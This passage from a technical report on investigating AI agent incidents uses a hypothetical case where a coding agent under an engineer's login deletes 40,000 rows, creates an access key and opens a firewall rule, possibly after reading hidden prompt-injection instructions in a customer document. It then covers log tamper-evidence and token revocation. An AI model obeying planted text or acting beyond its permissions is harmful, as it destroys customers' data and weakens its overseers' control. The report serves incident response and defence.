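| Separate subtasks in several tools | 0.06 (0.03) | 1 (0.79) | 1 (1) |
| Agents that start other agents | 1 (0.50) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| Repeated attempts after failures | 0.04 (0.03) | 1 (0.68) | 1 (1) |

Traces alone did badly in two workflows because the median delegation was split into 35 unconnected pieces of trace in one and 55 in the other. The combined method found every event and so scored 1, but this score does not penalise including events from someone else's task. Putting a whole day's activity into one group would also score 1. Mishra and Sharad therefore counted how many groupings were consistent with the logs. For the combined method, the median was 1,543 in the first workflow, 107,718 in the second and 1,107 in the third.

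With the delegation field, the method finds every event and leaves only one possible grouping, but Mishra and Sharad point out that this is true by construction for events that pass through the gateway. Their simulation sent only 80% of calls through it. They also chose the simulation's settings to stress the other methods, so the results do not measure how often investigators fail in real companies.

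The overhead looks small. In a trial with about 70,000 events from real tool calls, the extra fields increased the average record from 341 to 588 bytes, and the gateway added no more than 0.29 milliseconds to 95% of calls. Mishra and Sharad expect both to rise at production scale. By their count, a typical search takes one to three steps instead of six to fourteen, but those numbers depend partly on how one counts steps, and both work at Splunk, a Cisco company that sells software for searching logs.

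### Measuring how much of the chain a record shows

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures that a company can use to check, before an incident, whether its logs are good enough. Both concern the chain of parties behind an action, from the program that executed it to the person who started the task.

Attribution Completeness is the share of relevant actions for which the record identifies the whole chain:

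*actions with a complete chain* / *all relevant actions*

Attribution Chain Depth is the average number of parties that the record identifies, counting from the executing program and stopping at the first gap:

*parties identified before the first gap, added up over all relevant actions* / *all relevant actions*

For the three actions of Dana's agent, the joined record gives:

| Action | True chain | Parties identified |
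|---|---|---|
| Delete rows | Database client, coding-agent-7, Dana | 3 of 3 |
| Create access key | Cloud command tool, coding-agent-7, Dana | 3 of 3 |
| Open firewall rule | Cloud command tool, network script, coding-agent-7, Dana | 1 of 4 |

Attribution Completeness is 2/3, or 67%. Attribution Chain Depth is (3 + 3 + 1)/3, or about 2.3, compared with 3.3 for a perfect record. The target's log contains Dana's name for the firewall rule, but her name doesn't count because the script and the agent between her and the command tool are missing. This is sensible, since a record that linked the command tool directly to Dana would wrongly suggest that she ran it herself.

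If the investigator accepted the match by time, completeness would rise to 100% and depth to 3.3 without any new evidence, so a company that reports these figures should also state what it accepts as a match. Both measures compare the record with the true chain, which investigators of a real incident usually do not have. The measures are better suited to exercises in which a company stages an incident and checks what it can reconstruct from its logs.

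Nian and colleagues also show that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check. If a company requires approval before an agent deletes data but does not log approvals, an auditor cannot tell whether Dana's agent followed the rule, however many deletions the company logs.

The paper gives no measured values of completeness or depth for any system. Its evidence comes from three other tests:

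- A scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Nian and colleagues argue that projects with such flaws are unlikely to keep trustworthy records, but the scan did not test the records themselves.
- A program that checks tool calls before they run blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds. The program wrote signed records of the tool, its parameters and the decision, but captured only part of the chain behind each call.
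- A method that hides statistical patterns in agents' text identified the right agent for 82–87% of the text. After the researchers removed all agent identifiers, it still attributed 22–24% at the level of agents, while the alternatives managed at most 4%. This could help with a disputed email, but deleted rows contain no text to examine.

Nian and colleagues developed all three tools themselves and acknowledge that independent tests would strengthen the case. They have not yet fully audited a deployed system. Still, the delay of 8.3 milliseconds suggests that speed is not a good reason to leave tool calls unrecorded.

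### Why an agent's own log is weak evidence

Much of the join depends on the agent's log, which in Dana's case is a file on a laptop where the agent can run shell commands. Either the agent or Dana could alter or delete the file, and Dana may have reasons to blame the agent. Oswal and Cadeddu consider a log adequate for debugging but inadequate in a dispute when the party it describes writes, stores and displays it. The agent's summary of its work is even weaker evidence, because a model can describe its own actions incorrectly even if nobody tampers with the file.

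The agent's program can send each log entry immediately to another machine, using a credential that permits adding entries but not changing them. The agent could still stop sending entries or send false ones, but it could not alter those already stored. A gateway is better because it records the requests that pass through it without relying on the agent to report them.

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a log on four levels:

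| Level | Protection | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with write access can change entries unnoticed |
| 1 | Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries |
| 2 | Hash-chained | A change to one entry breaks the links after it |
| 3 | Signed | An outsider can check the entries without relying on the system that wrote them |

In a hash-chained log, each entry includes a hash of the one before it. If someone changed "40,000 rows" to "40 rows" in the entry for 14:05, the hash in the next entry would no longer match. Someone who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate the later hashes, so the company should keep a recent hash somewhere else or sign the entries with a key that neither the agent nor Dana can reach.

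Even with signatures, an operator with access to both the database and the signing service could rewrite the history and sign it again, which Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge is true of their own system. Anyone with an earlier copy of the log could detect the change, so it helps to give copies to an outside party. A set of valid entries may also be incomplete, so an exported log needs to be labeled with the period it covers and whether anything is missing. Oswal and Cadeddu got this wrong in their own software at first and later corrected it.

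If the security team signs the agent's log at 14:30, the signature can reveal later changes but not any that the agent made between 14:05 and 14:30. A signature also doesn't show that the entries are true. The request identifier A81 is particularly useful because the database generated it and it also appears in the agent's log. The agent cannot edit the database's log, and unless it could read that log, it must have received A81 in the response to its own request.

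### Which program acted, whose authority it used and who caused it to act

Suppose the agent's task involves reading documents that customers have uploaded, and one document contains hidden instructions for any AI agent that reads it to delete the customer table, create an access key and open a firewall rule. The agent reads the document at 14:04 and starts to follow the instructions at 14:05. An attack that gets an agent to treat outside text as a command is called prompt injection.

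A complete, signed record would show that coding-agent-7 deleted the rows and that it used Dana's authority. It would show the same in three quite different cases:

| What happened before the deletion | Program that acted | Authority used | What caused the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana told the agent to delete the rows | coding-agent-7 | Dana's | Dana's instruction |
| Dana asked it to remove test data, and it chose the wrong table | coding-agent-7 | Dana's | The agent's error, perhaps encouraged by a vague request |
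| The agent read the planted instructions | coding-agent-7 | Dana's | The hidden text, which the agent failed to treat as untrusted |

Mishra and Sharad's records would place the deletion under Dana's delegation in all three cases. Mishra and Sharad say that finding the cause is outside their system's scope, but they suggest watching for changes in what an agent does under one delegation, such as the first time it shares a file or opens a more sensitive kind of data. Such a change is worth reviewing, though it could come from an attack, a vague task or a sensible step that nobody had foreseen.

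Attribution Completeness could also reach 100% when the record doesn't include the name of the person who planted the text. The chain runs from the database client through the agent to Dana and doesn't include whoever wrote the document. Nian and colleagues allow for a wider map of which components influenced one another when several produce an outcome together. Extending the map to documents would require recording everything the agent read.

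That record is the main evidence of cause, but OpenTelemetry's conventions leave it optional. If it shows the hidden text entering the session a minute before the deletion, the investigator has a strong lead but not proof, because the agent might have deleted the rows anyway. The company can test this by repeating the task in an isolated copy of the system, several times with the hidden text and several times without it, since a model may act differently each time. If the agent repeats the deletion in most runs with the text and in none without it, the text very probably caused the original deletion.

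People still have to judge who is responsible. Logs can inform that judgement, but a field labelled "actor" is not enough to decide it. The author of the hidden text intended the harm, but the company gave an agent that reads customers' documents permission to delete customers' data, and the agent's vendor may have promised protection against such attacks. More than one of them can be at fault, and the answer may depend on contracts and on what each could have foreseen.

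The security team can cut off the agent and decide which changes to reverse before it knows the cause. It needs to look for planted text before anyone restarts the task, because a new agent with new credentials would read the same document. Finding the text's author may require joining logs again, since the document's history shows only which account uploaded it, and an agent may have been using that account too.

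## How tokens and sessions are revoked

At 14:12 Dana's security team does not know who or what is doing the damage under her login, but it can already revoke the login's tokens. The authorization server that issued them can record the revocation immediately. But the database, the cloud account and the network each accept or reject requests separately, and many services do so without contacting that server.

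### Why a service can go on accepting a withdrawn token

A signed token, such as the earlier example for the customer database, contains everything the service needs to decide whether to accept it. When the agent presents the token, the service checks the signature with the issuer's public key, compares the expiry time with its own clock and reads the permissions. None of these change when the issuer withdraws the token, so the agent's token, which expires at 15:00, would keep working for 48 minutes after the order to revoke it.

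A service has to check an opaque token with the issuer on each request, so it can refuse the first request made after the token is revoked. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes the choice between opaque and signed tokens as a matter of how much work each requires. Fast revocation requires someone to keep a record of every token and the service to communicate with the issuer. Signed tokens avoid most of that work.

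### Short lifetimes

The simplest remedy is to issue access tokens that expire soon. The client then has to use its refresh token often, and the authorization server can refuse each time. If the agent's access tokens lasted five minutes instead of an hour, revoking its refresh token at 14:12 would end its access by 14:17.

When an access token expires, an agent with a working refresh token can get another access token. To cut the agent off, the team has to revoke the refresh token and then wait for the current access token to expire. The same is true of Microsoft 365, where access tokens expire after an hour by default, according to CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025).

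With five-minute tokens, each of Dana's programs contacts the authorization server twelve times an hour instead of once. If that server fails, all of them stop within five minutes. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable and less pleasant to use without eliminating the risk. Even five minutes gives an agent time to do serious damage, as when one deleted 40,000 rows in less than a minute.

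### The revocation endpoint

Lodderstedt and colleagues standardised a revocation endpoint, an address at the authorization server to which a client can send a token it no longer needs. It works as follows:

1. The client sends the token together with its own credentials.
2. The server authenticates the client and checks that it issued the token to that client. If not, it refuses the request.
3. The server invalidates the token immediately, although in a large system some machines may learn of this later than others.
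4. If the client sent a refresh token, the server should also invalidate every access token from the same grant, provided that it can revoke access tokens at all. A grant is one approval by a user, such as Dana's consent to one application.

The OAuth token revocation standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. Even if a server follows the recommendation, a service that does not check with the server will still accept a signed access token after it is revoked. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)*, an analysis by the German security company ERNW, notes that calling the revocation endpoint informs only the authorization server. Microsoft Entra does not offer this endpoint.

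Lodderstedt and colleagues designed the endpoint for users who log out or uninstall an application, not as a defence against stolen tokens. Only the client that received a token can revoke it through the endpoint, and in Dana's incident that client is the agent's own program. The security team would need either the token and the program's credentials, or administrative access to the authorization server, which can withdraw grants without a request from the client.

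The server's reply can also mislead someone working in a hurry, because it reports success whether the server revoked the token or the token was invalid to begin with. An engineer who copies only half a token out of a log gets the same reply as one who revokes the right token. Sending a harmless request with the token afterwards would show whether it still works.

*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a second endpoint for security teams and identity providers. The caller identifies a user, for instance by email address, and the server must revoke all of that user's refresh tokens and require a new login. The server should also invalidate access tokens, but Parecki accepts that this may not be feasible. A successful reply means only that revocation has begun, so a team that needs to know when it finishes must arrange a separate notification. The proposal is an Internet-Draft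 that was due to expire on 29 August 2026, though Parecki may have renewed it.

The request names a user, not a client, so it would log Dana out of every program that uses that server. Parecki also warns that anyone who can send such requests can lock people out at will. The credential for this endpoint should therefore allow only these requests, and a company should keep it off machines where agents run.

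### Asking the issuer at each request

Introspection is the query that a service sends to find out whether a token is still good. Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, standardised it. The service authenticates itself, so that attackers cannot use the query to test guessed tokens, and sends the token it has received. For a valid token the authorization server replies that it is active and can add the user, the client, the permissions and the expiry time. For a revoked token the reply is only:

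```json
{
  "active": false
}
```

The server gives the same reply whether a token is expired, revoked or invented, and it should leave out the reason the token is invalid. The service refuses the request in each case.

Introspection stops an access token at the next request after revocation, but every request has to wait for the authorization server. Tulshibagwale's *CAEP Best Practices* notes that a single system in a large organisation may receive hundreds of thousands of requests a second. According to ERNW, Microsoft does not offer introspection in Entra because an extra round trip for every call would add too much overhead. If the authorization server is unreachable, the service must either refuse every request or accept tokens it cannot check.

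A service can reduce the load by caching each response for a while, but it may then accept a revoked token until the cached response expires. If the database caches responses for five minutes and last checked the agent's token at 14:11, it will accept the token until 14:16, even if the issuer revoked it at 14:12. Richer forbids caching a response beyond the token's own expiry time and suggests that highly sensitive systems cache none.

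Introspection also works with signed tokens, so a company can use it for only some actions. The database could check signed tokens locally for reads and query the issuer only before a deletion. The cloud account could do the same before it creates a key. This would add few requests to the issuer, because deletions and key creation are much rarer than reads, and it would have blocked any further deletions after 14:12.

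### Pushed events

A service doesn't have to check every token with the issuer if the issuer notifies it of changes. When Lodderstedt and colleagues wrote their standard in 2013, no standard existed for such notifications. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation (2025), which publishes standards for online identity, approved one called the Shared Signals Framework. It also approved the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which defines messages about sessions.

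In the framework, a transmitter sends messages to a receiver. The receiver requests a stream from the transmitter and lists the event types to include. The transmitter replies with the types it will deliver. It then either pushes each event to the receiver or holds it until the receiver requests new ones. Each event is a signed JSON message about a subject, which can be a user, a device, a session or a combination of these.

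*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines several events, of which `session-revoked` is the most relevant here. Other events indicate that a credential has changed, that a device no longer meets the company's rules, or that a user's risk level has risen. The receiving service's own policy determines how it responds to an event. For example, a service that receives notice that Dana's session was revoked can end its own session with her, restrict it, or take no action.

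Tulshibagwale describes how an application could act on a `session-revoked` event without keeping a list of who is logged in. The application runs on machines in several regions and accepts any valid access token. When the event arrives, the application stores the user's name and the event's time in a cache, which it copies to every machine. On each request, the machine looks up the user in its local copy and refuses the token if it was issued before the stored time.

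If the time stored for Dana is 14:12, a token issued at 14:00 fails and one she gets by logging in at 14:20 works. But a token the agent gets with a refresh token at 14:13 would also work, so the authorization server has to revoke the refresh token before or at the same time as it sends the event.

Tulshibagwale's company sells products built on these standards, and the paper presents events as a replacement for short-lived tokens. Events do remove the introspection query from each request, but a broken event stream is harder to detect than a failed query. A service that cannot reach the issuer for introspection detects the failure immediately. If an event stream breaks, the service receives no revocations and goes on accepting tokens as if none had been revoked. Tulshibagwale recommends that receivers regularly request a test event and raise an alarm if none arrives.

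A company could also publish a compact list of withdrawn tokens for its services to download, as Parecki suggests for signed tokens. A service would keep accepting a withdrawn token until it next downloaded the list. An earlier draft for such a list expired without becoming a standard.

### From the administrator's click to the refused request

Microsoft's continuous access evaluation is based on CAEP and connects Entra to services such as Exchange Online, which handles mail. Suppose that Dana's agent also reads her mail. Revocation would then proceed as follows:

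1. The administrator chooses "Revoke session" on Dana's profile page. Entra sets a field in her record, `signInSessionsValidFromDateTime`, to the current time. According to Microsoft, this invalidates the refresh tokens of all her applications and the session cookies in her browser, whichever device they are on.
2. Entra sends a revocation event to the services that subscribe to such events, including Exchange.
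3. The agent requests mail with an access token that has not expired. Exchange checks the token and then looks for a revocation event for Dana.
4. Exchange finds the event and refuses the request. It returns the standard error code 401, along with a message called a claims challenge.
5. The agent's program recognises the challenge, stops using its stored access token and sends its refresh token and the challenge to Entra.
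6. Entra checks all its conditions again and requires Dana to sign in.

The claims challenge tells the client what kind of token would be acceptable. In the example in Microsoft's *How to use Continuous Access Evaluation enabled APIs in your applications*, it decodes to:

```json
{
  "access_token": {
    "nbf": {
      "essential": true,
      "value": "1604106651"
    }
  }
}
```

`nbf` stands for "not before", so the service is requesting a token that became valid at or after the given time. The service makes the same comparison of times as Tulshibagwale's application, but also sends the result to the client.

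Step 6 is risky when a person and an agent share a login. The sign-in request may appear as an ordinary login window on Dana's screen, and she may well complete it out of habit, which would give the agent a new session with her full approval. Somebody should warn her before the administrator carries out this step.

Five events cause Entra to notify the services, according to Microsoft:

- An administrator deletes or disables the user's account.
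- Somebody changes or resets the user's password.
- An administrator turns on multifactor authentication for the user.
- An administrator revokes all of the user's refresh tokens.
- Microsoft's risk detection rates the user as high risk.

All five apply to the whole user, so an administrator can't use them to revoke one session and leave the others, and each would affect Dana as well as the agent. Services can also enforce network location rules themselves by checking each request's address against a list of permitted ones. This could distinguish Dana from an agent running in a vendor's data centre, but not from one running on her laptop.

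### Why Microsoft's tokens may live for 28 hours

An ordinary Entra access token lasts about an hour because Entra normally rechecks access only when the token expires. Continuous access evaluation notifies services of important changes as they happen, so Microsoft allows tokens in sessions that use it to last up to 28 hours. The longer lifetime makes applications less dependent on Entra being available at any given moment, and Microsoft's software library renews the tokens well before they expire.

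Both the service and the client have to support the system. A client declares its support with the value `cp1` when it asks for a token, and Microsoft warns developers to handle the claims challenge before declaring support. A program that does not understand the challenge may keep resending the refused token. ERNW found that the client can choose an ordinary token for each request, even at a service that supports the system. Revocation events are not meant to reach ordinary tokens, so an agent whose program never declares `cp1` can usually keep using its token until it expires.

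Security specialists disagree about the long token lifetime. In *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous*, lydiagraslie argues that a long-lived token the issuer can revoke at any time is safer than a short-lived one it can stop only at renewal. ERNW objects that this holds only if every relevant change produces an event and every service acts on it promptly. Services vary considerably in which changes they cover and how quickly they act.

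Which of them is right depends on whether anyone notices the problem. In Dana's incident an alarm goes off and an administrator acts, so at a supported service the 28-hour token may stop working well before a one-hour token would have expired. If a thief copies an access token and nobody notices, the longer lifetime gives the thief a day instead of an hour. The lifetime matters less for an unnoticed agent with a refresh token, because the agent can renew its access either way. According to ERNW, a company can restore the usual lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes by setting a rule on how often users must sign in.

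### Browser cookies

A person who logs in to a website through Entra usually receives two cookies, one from Entra and one from the website. Microsoft explains that Entra cannot directly revoke the website's cookie. The website controls how long that cookie is valid and may not send the user back to Entra until the cookie expires. A browser agent that is already logged in could keep using the website after Entra has revoked everything it controls.

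The website has to end that session itself. An administrator can do this in the website's settings, if it has such a control. Some websites use software to synchronise their list of users with Entra's, and can be set up to end a person's sessions automatically when the company disables their account in Entra. A website that supports CAEP could act on a `session-revoked` event instead.

### Denying cloud sessions by their start time

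Amazon Web Services (AWS) cannot revoke a role's temporary credentials once it has issued them, according to its *Permissions for temporary security credentials*. But AWS evaluates the credentials' permissions at every request, so an administrator can block all access by removing those permissions, even while the credentials remain valid.

AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button, "Revoke active sessions", that does this for a role. It attaches a policy called `AWSRevokeOlderSessions`, which denies every action to sessions that started before a given time. If an administrator pressed the button at 14:12, the policy would look roughly like this:

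```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": {
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": "*",
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "DateLessThan": {
        "aws:TokenIssueTime": "2026-11-10T14:12:30Z"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

AWS sets the time in the policy about 30 seconds after the click because the policy takes a moment to reach all AWS regions, and a session could start in the meantime. Anyone who assumes the role after that time can work normally. Dana may also have to delete the old credentials that Amazon's command-line tool stores on her laptop, since the tool otherwise keeps using them until they expire.

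The method is fast and needs no cooperation from the client, but if twenty engineers use the role, all twenty lose their sessions and possibly unsaved work. An agent that can use Dana's underlying login can also assume the role again at 14:13 and start a session that the policy does not cover, so the team has to cut off that login first.

The access key from 14:06 is a static key, which has no expiry time. Requests signed with a static key do not contain `aws:TokenIssueTime`, so the condition never matches and the denial does not apply. Somebody has to find and delete the key. The agent may already have used it to obtain temporary credentials, so the team should also attach the time-based denial to the account that owns the key.

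Companies that manage their engineers' access through IAM Identity Center, a separate AWS service, cannot use this method to edit the roles it creates. According to AWS's *Revoke user access*, they cut off a single user with a denial policy that they must prepare in advance.

### Cutting off the agent and not Dana

Most of these methods act on a user or a role, so revoking Dana's sessions to stop the agent also locks her out. The team can cut off the agent alone only if it already has its own credential or session to revoke.

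If Dana approved the agent as a separate application, its tokens come from a different grant than her deployment tool's tokens. The authorization server can then revoke the agent's grant, including its refresh token, without interrupting her other programs. This does not work if the agent copied a token from her command-line tool, because that token belongs to the tool's grant.

**A separate cloud session.** AWS can deny one session by name without touching the others in the same role. Had the agent's session used the name suggested earlier, the policy would need only this statement:

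```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringLike": {
      "aws:userid": "AROAEXAMPLE:dana-coding-agent-7-run-12"
    }
  }
}
```

The part before the colon is the role's identifier. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* points out that the session name can change if the agent uses one role to assume another. The source identity is a better choice for a denial because it carries over to later roles and cannot change once a program has set it. The company must set it to the agent's name, because if it contains Dana's, the denial stops her too.

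In AWS, an agent that has lost its own permissions may still be able to access a storage bucket, because the bucket can have a separate policy that grants access. An explicit denial overrides that policy.

If all the agent's requests go through one of Amazon's managed MCP servers, the team can instead deny every request marked as coming through that server. The agent could still get around this by using its shell.

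**A separate session at other services.** In CAEP, the subject of a `session-revoked` event can be one session of one user. A simplified event for Dana's agent would contain:

```json
{
  "sub_id": {
    "format": "complex",
    "user": {
      "format": "iss_sub",
      "iss": "example-login",
      "sub": "dana"
    },
    "session": {
      "format": "opaque",
      "id": "session-agent-1400"
    }
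  },
  "events": {
    "session-revoked": {
      "initiating_entity": "admin"
    }
  }
}
```

The event applies only to sessions that match every part of the subject, so Dana's other sessions continue. This works only if the receiving service recognises the session identifier. Tulshibagwale's example application stores only the user and the time, so it would end all of Dana's sessions. An agent in a vendor's cloud browser has its own cookies and so usually its own session, which Dana may be able to end from the website's list of logged-in devices.

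ERNW describes Microsoft's Token Protection, in which Entra accepts only refresh tokens bound to a key in the device's security chip. If the agent runs on its own registered machine, an administrator can disable that machine without affecting the person's laptop. A CAEP event can also name a user and a device together. If the agent and the person share a laptop, the binding doesn't separate them, because both can use the laptop's key. Token Protection also generally doesn't cover applications in a browser.

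A company has to set up all of these before an incident. If the agent has used Dana's ordinary login since 14:00, the team should cut off both and let her back in. While customer data is disappearing, locking out one engineer for ten minutes is the smaller harm, and a colleague with a separate login can watch over her deployment. The order of the steps matters:

1. Disable Dana's login and revoke her refresh tokens, so that the agent cannot renew its access or start new sessions.
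2. Deny the sessions and access tokens that already exist, wherever a service allows it.
3. Delete the key from 14:06 and any other key that she does not recognise.
4. Check for new keys again, because the agent may have created another during the first three steps.
5. Enable Dana's login and have her sign in on a machine the agent cannot reach.

If the agent is still running on her laptop when she signs in there, it can get the new credentials the same way it got the old ones.

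### What each method reaches

The table describes each method used alone. An entry of "no" means that the credential goes on working.

| Method | Refresh tokens | Issued access tokens | Browser cookies | Static keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short access token lifetime | No | At expiry | No | No |
| Revocation endpoint | Yes | If the server supports it and the service asks the issuer | No | No |
| Introspection | No | At the next query, once the issuer has withdrawn the token | No | No |
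| CAEP event | No | If the service receives the event and acts on it | If the website receives the event and acts on it | No |
| Microsoft's session revocation with continuous access evaluation | Yes, all of the user's | At supported services, with supported clients | Entra's own, and those of supported applications | No |
| AWS denial by start time | No | All earlier temporary credentials of the role | Console sessions that use the role | No |
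| AWS denial by session name or source identity | No | Only the matching sessions | Only matching console sessions | No |
| Ending the session at the website | No | No | Yes | No |
| Deleting the key | No | No | No | Yes |

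## How long revoked credentials keep working

The exposure window is the sum of three delays: the time to detect the problem, the time to decide what to revoke, and the time for the revocation to take effect at every service (propagation). In Dana's incident, detection took five minutes (14:05 to 14:10) and the decision took two (14:10 to 14:12), so the window was seven minutes plus propagation.

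An agent with several credentials keeps its access until the last of them stops working. If the team revokes a credential *r* minutes after the order, and services go on accepting it for another *p* minutes, then:

exposure window = detection + decision + the largest value of (*r* + *p*) among the agent's credentials

Suppose the team disables Dana's login at 14:13 but does not find the 14:06 access key until 14:40. The window is then at least 35 minutes, even if the cloud provider deletes keys in seconds.

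The length of the window does not measure the harm. Dana's agent took all three harmful actions before the alarm, so faster revocation would not have saved any rows. It would have limited what the agent could do next with a new key and an open firewall.

Deciding whether to revoke a credential takes time because revocation also interrupts legitimate work. In October 2026, Railway advised customers about a security incident that might have exposed their Google Cloud keys, which belonged to service accounts (accounts for programs). EconoTimes' *Railway Issues Guidance for Potentially Exposed Google Cloud Keys* (2026) points out that disabling a service account interrupts every program that uses it. A company can save some of this time by agreeing in advance which accounts the engineer on duty may disable without asking anyone.

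### Why a deleted key can still work

A large cloud provider checks credentials on many servers, often in several parts of the world. Each server, or group of servers, keeps its own copy of the list of valid keys. When an administrator deletes a key, the provider records the deletion in one place and sends it to the other copies, which receive it at different times. Engineers call this design eventual consistency because the copies can differ until the update reaches them all. *Troubleshoot IAM* describes AWS's identity service as eventually consistent.

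The design keeps the service fast and lets it continue when some servers fail. If the provider waited for every copy to confirm a change, one unreachable server could hold up the deletion. A few minutes of disagreement between copies hardly matters when someone changes a display name, but after a key is deleted it means that some servers still accept the key while others refuse it.

Suppose that a provider has three servers and sends each request to one of them at random. After an administrator deletes a key, server A receives the change in 5 seconds, server B in 3 minutes and server C in 16 minutes:

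| Time since deletion | Server A | Server B | Server C | Share of requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 seconds | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | All |
| 5 seconds–3 minutes | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts | Two thirds |
| 3–16 minutes | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts | One third |
| After 16 minutes | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | None |

The propagation time that belongs in the exposure window runs until the last accepted request, which a tester would measure at close to 16 minutes. A tester who sends a request every ten seconds and stops at the first refusal would typically stop after about half a minute, while later requests could still be accepted.

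An agent can get a request accepted with a revoked key without trying to evade the revocation. Many programs automatically repeat a failed request, and the repeated request may reach a server that still accepts the key.

Signed access tokens that services never check with the issuer are a separate cause of delay.

### Microsoft Entra: from seconds to 90 minutes

In continuous access evaluation, Entra notifies services of revocations. ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) measured how many of Microsoft's services support this and how fast they react.

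To count the services that support continuous access evaluation, ERNW requested an access token for each Microsoft service it could reach. In each request, it declared that the client supported the feature. If the service did too, the token contained a matching claim. ERNW obtained tokens for 780 services but could not read 40 of them because they were encrypted. Of the other 740, 33 (about 4.5%) had the claim.

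That percentage gives equal weight to a minor internal service and Exchange, so it doesn't show what share of a company's activity is protected. It matters more which services support the protection. Power BI and Azure DevOps do, but ERNW found no sign of support in Azure Resource Manager, which administrators use to create and delete cloud resources, or in Azure's storage and key vault services. If Dana's company used Azure, the services most like the ones her agent damaged would not be protected, and an access token for them could keep working for up to 90 minutes after an administrator disabled her account.

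Clients can still choose ordinary tokens at supported services, and ERNW saw Microsoft's own web portals do so.

ERNW ran a script that used a test account to call one service every ten seconds. A tester triggered an event by hand in the administration portal and timed how long the service took to refuse a call. ERNW tested eight kinds of event at four services and measured each combination three times. The table gives the shortest and longest times for the events most relevant here. Microsoft Graph is an interface that programs use to reach many Microsoft services.

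| Event | SharePoint | Teams | Microsoft Graph | Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator deletes the account | 10–30 s | 20–90 s | 10–20 s | 40–90 s |
| Administrator disables the account | 10–30 s | 20 s | 20 s–2 min | 1 min 50 s–5 min 10 s |
| Administrator resets the password | 30–40 s | 20–90 s | 1 min 20 s–4 min 50 s | 4 min 10 s–5 min 10 s |
| Administrator revokes all refresh tokens | 20–30 s | 10–20 s | 50 s–5 min | 2 min 50 s–5 min |
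| Microsoft rates the user as high risk | 2 min 20 s–3 min 30 s | 2 min 10 s–2 min 40 s | 2 min 40 s–5 min | 2 min 50 s–5 min 20 s |
| Request comes from outside the permitted network | At once | At once | At once | At once |

SharePoint and Teams mostly rejected the token within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange often took about five minutes. ERNW suspects a fixed internal process because so many results at Exchange and Graph fell close to five minutes. A cache that refreshes every five minutes would produce this pattern, but nobody outside Microsoft can check whether one exists.

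Three measurements are enough to show that Exchange is usually slower than SharePoint, but not to find the longest delay. If repeated runs behave alike, a fourth run has a one in four chance of taking longer than the first three. The script also stopped at the first refusal. ERNW found that services sometimes accepted further requests after refusing one, probably because several servers handle the requests and do not all update at the same time. Revoked credentials may therefore keep working for longer than the table shows.

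Network rules took effect immediately because the service applies them itself, without waiting for a revocation event. But they don't revoke credentials, so ERNW's token, which failed outside the company network, worked again inside it.

At Graph, disabling the account stopped the token after 20 seconds to 2 minutes, while revoking the refresh tokens took 5 minutes in two of the three runs. Disabling may also stop some tokens that continuous access evaluation does not cover. In earlier tests that ERNW cites, the security specialist Fabian Bader found that deleting or disabling an account sometimes stopped such tokens, though Bader measured each case only once.

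A person whose account was disabled may not regain access as soon as the team re-enables it. After ERNW re-enabled an account, Entra issued new tokens immediately, but the services took at least 15 minutes to accept them. If Dana's team disabled her account at 14:12 and re-enabled it at 14:25, she might not be able to read her mail until 14:40 or later. kabinet's *Exploring Eventual Consistency amongst major cloud service providers*, a blogger's account of informal tests, describes the same wait. In a single run from those tests, disabling an Entra user took effect after about 14 seconds, which fits ERNW's faster results.

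### Google API keys: up to 23 minutes

According to Google's console, a deleted API key can no longer make requests. Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, tested this for the security company Aikido. In each of ten trials over two days, Leon created a key, deleted it, and then sent three to five requests a second until several minutes had passed without a successful request. Unlike ERNW, Leon measured the time to the last accepted request.

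Deleted keys kept working for between almost 8 and almost 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. Access declined unevenly. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another, so a single refused request is poor evidence that a key has stopped working.

The success rate also varied by location. In five further trials, Leon sent requests at the same time from virtual machines in the eastern United States, western Europe and Southeast Asia. Over the whole window, the median success rate was about 49% for the American and European machines and 22% for the Asian one. If a company tests a deleted key from one office, its result may therefore differ from what an agent would get in a data centre on another continent.

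The delay depends on the type of credential. Keys for BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, and for Maps behaved like those for Gemini, Google's AI model, but two other kinds of credential stopped much sooner:

| Google credential | Time until it stopped working |
|---|---|
| Ordinary API key | About 8–23 minutes |
| Newer Gemini API key, which starts with "AQ." | About 1 minute |
| Service account key | About 5 seconds |

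Leon argues that Google could revoke ordinary API keys faster, because it already does so for other credentials at a similar scale. This is persuasive, but the systems may differ so much that moving ordinary keys to a faster one would take a lot of work. Leon ran the ten trials only on ordinary keys and describes the other two types much more briefly, so the figures for those two are less certain. A program can use a service account key to obtain access tokens, and Leon does not report whether tokens issued before the key was deleted also stopped working.

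Google at first closed Leon's report as "won't fix", saying the delay was a known property of the system and not a security problem. PPC Land (2026) reported the findings and that reply on 21 May. The next day Google reopened the report and classed it as P0, its most urgent category, according to an update in Leon's article. As of early December 2026 there were no public reports of a finished fix. Aikido sells security products and gains from attention to such flaws, but Leon describes the method in enough detail for others to repeat it.

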